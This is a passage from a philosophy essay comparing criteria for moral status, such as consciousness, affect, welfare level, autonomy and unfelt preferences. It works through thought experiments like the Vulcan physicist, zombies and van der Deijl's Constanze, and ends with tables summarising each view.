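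Chalmers finds this view much more tenable than affective sentientism, but he worries that it still excludes too many beings. He thinks killing a pure thinker, absorbed in mathematics with no wish to act, would be about as wrong as killing an ordinary human. Roelofs could answer that the thinker at least wants to go on thinking, and Chalmers isn't sure that a thinker without this motive is possible. He could use a Weather Watcher that only perceives as his example instead, but such a creature is close to a blob, and he is less certain of its moral status.

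The example is less persuasive if the thinker has no desires. Most people who object to killing a mathematician probably imagine interrupting someone in the middle of a proof. If the thinker did not care whether it finished, it would be harder to explain why killing it would be wrong.

Zombies are a harder problem for Roelofs. A Vulcan's conscious judgment that malaria research is important seems to have its effect by leading her to make plans and carry them out. A zombie version of her would have the same plans, for apparently the same reasons. We can even suppose that it never claims to feel anything, so it isn't mistaken about itself. A defender of Vulcans then has to say what consciousness adds to her judgment. Saying that her experience is rich doesn't help much, because if one neutral experience is worth nothing to her, it is unclear why ten thousand would be worth a lot.

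Consciousness might add direct acquaintance with what is valuable, rather than only information about it. But people are most plausibly acquainted with their own experience, and a Vulcan has no good or bad feelings to be acquainted with. She might be acquainted with a sunset or a proof, but then a zombie's knowledge of the same sunset also seems to count for something. For reasons like these, some philosophers reject the claim that moral status requires consciousness. Mogensen counts Shepherd and Kagan among a growing number of dissenters.

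### A person stuck at neutral

The creatures imagined so far have mostly been neutral by nature, but van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, imagines Constanze, a human who is neutral because of an illness. She is conscious but has no pleasures or other good experiences. If being conscious is itself slightly good for her, something slightly bad about her experience exactly cancels it. A treatment could give her a normal emotional life. Van der Deijl thinks we would clearly wrong her if we could easily provide it and didn't, even if she had been this way from birth.

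If he is right, Constanze's experience isn't good for her, so its being good for her can't be what gives her moral status. The same is true of Peaks, another of his characters, whose wonderful and horrendous experiences add up to zero, but nobody would say that Peaks doesn't matter.

Most affective sentientists talk about the *capacity* for good and bad feelings, which Peaks obviously has. Van der Deijl argues that the word is problematic. If it means what someone can feel right now, Constanze lacks the capacity. If it means what someone could feel after suitable changes, frozen embryos have it, and so might a present-day AI system that could become conscious with better technology. A sentientist has to exclude both because neither is conscious now.

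One might instead say that Constanze has the capacity because the relevant parts of her brain are intact. Van der Deijl answers with the case of El, who must stay awake during surgery and is offered ways to prevent panic. She can take a drug that blocks the brain centres that make experiences good or bad, or surgeons can take these centres out and put them back afterwards exactly as they were. El's experience would be the same either way, but only removing the centres takes away the capacity. It would be odd if she stopped mattering for two hours because of the method she chose.

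His own proposal is that every conscious being has a *level* of welfare, even if that level is neutral. The difference between Constanze and a radio is a bit like the difference between an empty bank account and no account. He supports this by imagining a choice between installing a module that makes an unconscious robot sentient and mostly happy, and giving a therapy to a conscious being that currently has no good or bad experiences. He thinks it would be unfair to the conscious being to pass it over and create a new subject.

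I find this convincing for Constanze and less so for the filter feeder with its single tone. Smithies would say that the filter feeder has no level of welfare at all, not even zero. If there is something it is like to be a creature, it doesn't obviously follow that this is good, bad or neutral *for* it.

A variant of El's case is also a problem for van der Deijl. Under a general anaesthetic she would feel nothing, so she would have no level of welfare for two hours, but she would certainly still matter. The natural explanation is that she has a past and a future in which things matter to her. An affective sentientist can give the same explanation of why she matters while her brain centres are in a dish. This explanation doesn't cover a version of Constanze who has been neutral from birth and will stay neutral unless someone treats her, which is the hardest case for affective sentientism to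 accommodate.

### Respecting beings that nothing can benefit

Mogensen agrees with Smithies that nothing can be good or bad for a being without affect, and that a Vulcan therefore isn't a welfare subject. But he thinks she still has moral status, because he rejects the assumption that only welfare subjects do.

Mogensen's example is Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate and coherent judgments about what is worthwhile, and acts on them. She is well informed, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, and she could fit this description without feeling joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain.

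He then argues that some of what we owe each other isn't about welfare. Suppose you secretly add meat to your vegan housemate's lentil stew because you think she needs the protein. Even if you are right about her health, you have wronged her, whether she avoids meat for her own sake or for the animals'. If we can wrong people without making them worse off, he sees no reason why we couldn't wrong someone who can't be made worse off.

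Something similar seems true of killing. Killing a person painlessly against their will is seriously wrong even if the rest of their life would contain nothing good on balance. Killing a gloomy person also doesn't seem much less wrong than killing a cheerful one, although the cheerful person loses more. Mogensen, following McMahan, thinks this is because killing fails to respect the person as someone who runs their own life. That would explain why killing Vulcans is wrong, and why they seem to matter so much more than the filter feeder although both are conscious.

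One could object that we respect people's choices because it matters to them whether they get their way, and that it wouldn't matter to Artemis. The stew example shows that overriding someone's choice can be wrong even if it doesn't upset them, since the housemate never finds out. But the housemate would be upset if she found out, whereas Artemis would only judge that someone had treated her wrongly. Whether that judgment is enough is much the same question as whether a Vulcan's desires are real desires, so people who weren't convinced by the physicist example probably won't be convinced by this one.

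Mogensen doesn't settle whether autonomy requires consciousness. If it doesn't, a zombie could be autonomous. One could add that autonomy matters morally only in conscious beings, but he worries that this resembles a prejudice against beings that aren't conscious.

### Ethics without consciousness

Other philosophers would stop asking whether creatures are conscious. Levy (2020) suggests in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* that mental states without any felt quality can contribute a lot to a creature's moral standing. Delon argues in *Agential value* that valence doesn't require sentience, so unconscious beings for which things have positive or negative valence would have moral status.

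In *Ethics Without Sentience*, Kammerer (2022) argues that if materialism is true, meaning that minds are nothing more than physical processes, then phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral importance. In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung sets out two of Kammerer's arguments and replies to both.

The first argument is about borderline cases. Suppose human consciousness is the process of making information available throughout the brain. The brains of rabbits and birds do something similar but not identical, and a future machine might too. According to Kammerer, nothing settles how similar a process must be to count as consciousness, so in many cases there is no fact about whether the creature is conscious. If moral status depended on consciousness, there would be no fact about whether these creatures matter, and we would have to decide arbitrarily.

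Dung accepts that there may be some borderline cases but doubts that there are many. The word "water" refers to a chemical kind with fairly sharp boundaries, even though people used it long before they knew any chemistry, and "conscious" may likewise refer to a kind of brain process with fairly sharp boundaries. He adds that ethics already involves vagueness. Perhaps you ought to give 10 dollars a month to charity and have no duty to give a million, but no single cent marks the point where the duty stops. More importantly, any other basis for moral status, such as preferences or rationality, would have borderline cases too.

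That last point seems right, and it applies equally to separate components, since a creature can be a borderline case of having desires or of having emotions. The comparison with water is less secure because, as Dung acknowledges, it depends on rejecting a popular form of physicalism, on which people can learn little from their ordinary idea of consciousness about which physical process it is. He rejects this view partly because it would undermine the moral importance of consciousness. Kammerer is unlikely to accept that reason as evidence about the mind.

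The second argument is about how we know that pain is bad. When we are in pain, introspection makes its badness seem obvious. But introspection also makes it seem obvious to many people that pain isn't a physical process, which is false if materialism is true. Kammerer concludes that we shouldn't trust introspection about the badness either. Dung replies that introspection is unreliable only about certain matters. Materialists still think people know when they are in pain, and a pain can be both physical and bad without contradiction.

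This shows that the belief that pain is bad could survive materialism, but not that introspection is a good way to acquire it. Kammerer (2024) has since replied to Dung in *Sentientism still under threat*, maintaining that the threat remains.

If felt pain doesn't matter as such, something else must matter. One candidate is strong preferences, whether or not the creature feels them. On this view, a burn would be bad because the creature wants it to stop. This proposal depends heavily on separability. If nothing can have preferences without feelings, a criterion based on preferences will include exactly the creatures that have both, and leaving consciousness out of the definition won't change any creature's status.

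### How the criteria compare

In the table, the Vulcan is the physicist, the blob sees only brightness, the pure thinker is conscious but has no desire to act, and the zombie behaves like a human.

| What moral status requires | Human | Asymbolic patient | Vulcan | Blob | Pure thinker | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any consciousness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conscious feeling, thought or action (Chalmers's fallback) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
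| Conscious pleasure or displeasure (Smithies) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Consciousness that presents reasons to act (Roelofs) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if her judgments do this | No | Only if it is moved to think | No |
| A level of welfare (van der Deijl) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Welfare or autonomy (Mogensen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little status, if any | Only if it governs its own thinking | Undecided |
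| Preferences, felt or unfelt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it prefers some thoughts to others | Yes |

The criteria apply to the asymbolic patient as they do to any other human, because the patient has plenty of other feelings and preferences. Such patients therefore don't help us decide who matters, though they may help us decide which *states* matter. If a patient feels a burn that isn't unpleasant and doesn't want it to stop, Smithies's view and the preference view both imply that the sensation itself isn't bad for them. A doctor should still treat the burn, because an infected hand will interfere with many things the patient does care about. Dung notes that cases like this count at most against the claim that every conscious experience matters, not against the claim that some do.

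The rows of the table differ only in the other columns, and none of the creatures in those columns is known to exist. Someone who believed these creatures were impossible could accept any row without changing how they treat any actual creature.

### All, any, one or most

The criteria also differ in how many components they require. For the animal on the sea floor, with the same invented figures as before, the probabilities of meeting each requirement are:

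| Requirement | If the components always occur together | If they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| At least three | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| One particular component | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least two | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Any one | 0.5 | 0.94 |

A criterion of moral status that requires desire, sensation, perception and emotion is plausible only if the four can't exist separately. Feldman's motorcyclist, who has been anaesthetised and has no sensations, would fail it. Yet it would still be wrong to kill him, even if the anaesthetic never wore off.

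A criterion that accepts any one of desire, sensation, perception or emotion is too broad. Perception needn't be felt, so a burglar alarm that detects movement might qualify. Requiring the component to be conscious excludes the alarm but still includes the blob. Chalmers falls back on a narrower version that drops bare sensation from the list. This version depends on the claim that thinking "that is red" makes a moral difference that seeing red does not.

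A criterion based on one particular component gives the same probability in both columns. In one sense this makes it more robust than the others, because a biologist can investigate whether the animal has affect without first finding out what else comes with it. But anyone who uses such a criterion has to explain why that component is the one that matters. The more often affect or desire occurs without the other, the more creatures people who choose affect and people who choose desire will disagree about.

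"At least two" and "at least three" are simple cluster criteria, which require no particular component. They have some appeal if we are unsure which component matters, because a creature with several is more likely to have the one that does. They are less convincing as an account of why a creature matters. If McMahan's unconnected individual, which has no desires, were in agony, the agony would be bad for it however few of the other components it had. Chalmers and Smithies, who disagree about much else, both think the capacity for such feelings is enough for moral status.

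One could repair the cluster criterion by counting affect as enough by itself and requiring creatures without it to have several other components together. This rule would include the sufferer and the Vulcan physicist and exclude the blob. It looks designed to fit these examples, unless there are two separate reasons to care about creatures. Mogensen's view provides two such reasons, since it bases one kind of moral status on welfare and another on autonomy.

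If the strong form of the objection is right, the motorcyclist, the blob, the unconnected individual and the Vulcan are all impossible, so none of them is a counterexample. We could then use any requirement in the table to identify the creatures that matter, and might as well use whichever is easiest to check. But we still wouldn't know which component explains their status. Smithies would keep his verdicts but lose some of his support for them, because his argument relies on Radioman, who would be impossible too.

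If the objection is wrong, a criterion that requires all four components fails, and so does one that any single component can satisfy, conscious or not. A cluster criterion that gives every component the same weight also fails if creatures like McMahan's are possible. Affective sentientism is still open to people who can accept that Vulcans don't matter morally, and consciousness sentientism to people who can accept that blobs do. People who can accept neither are left with Roelofs's view, Chalmers's fallback or Mogensen's two grounds. They must then either explain what a Vulcan has that her zombie twin lacks or accept that the twin may matter too.
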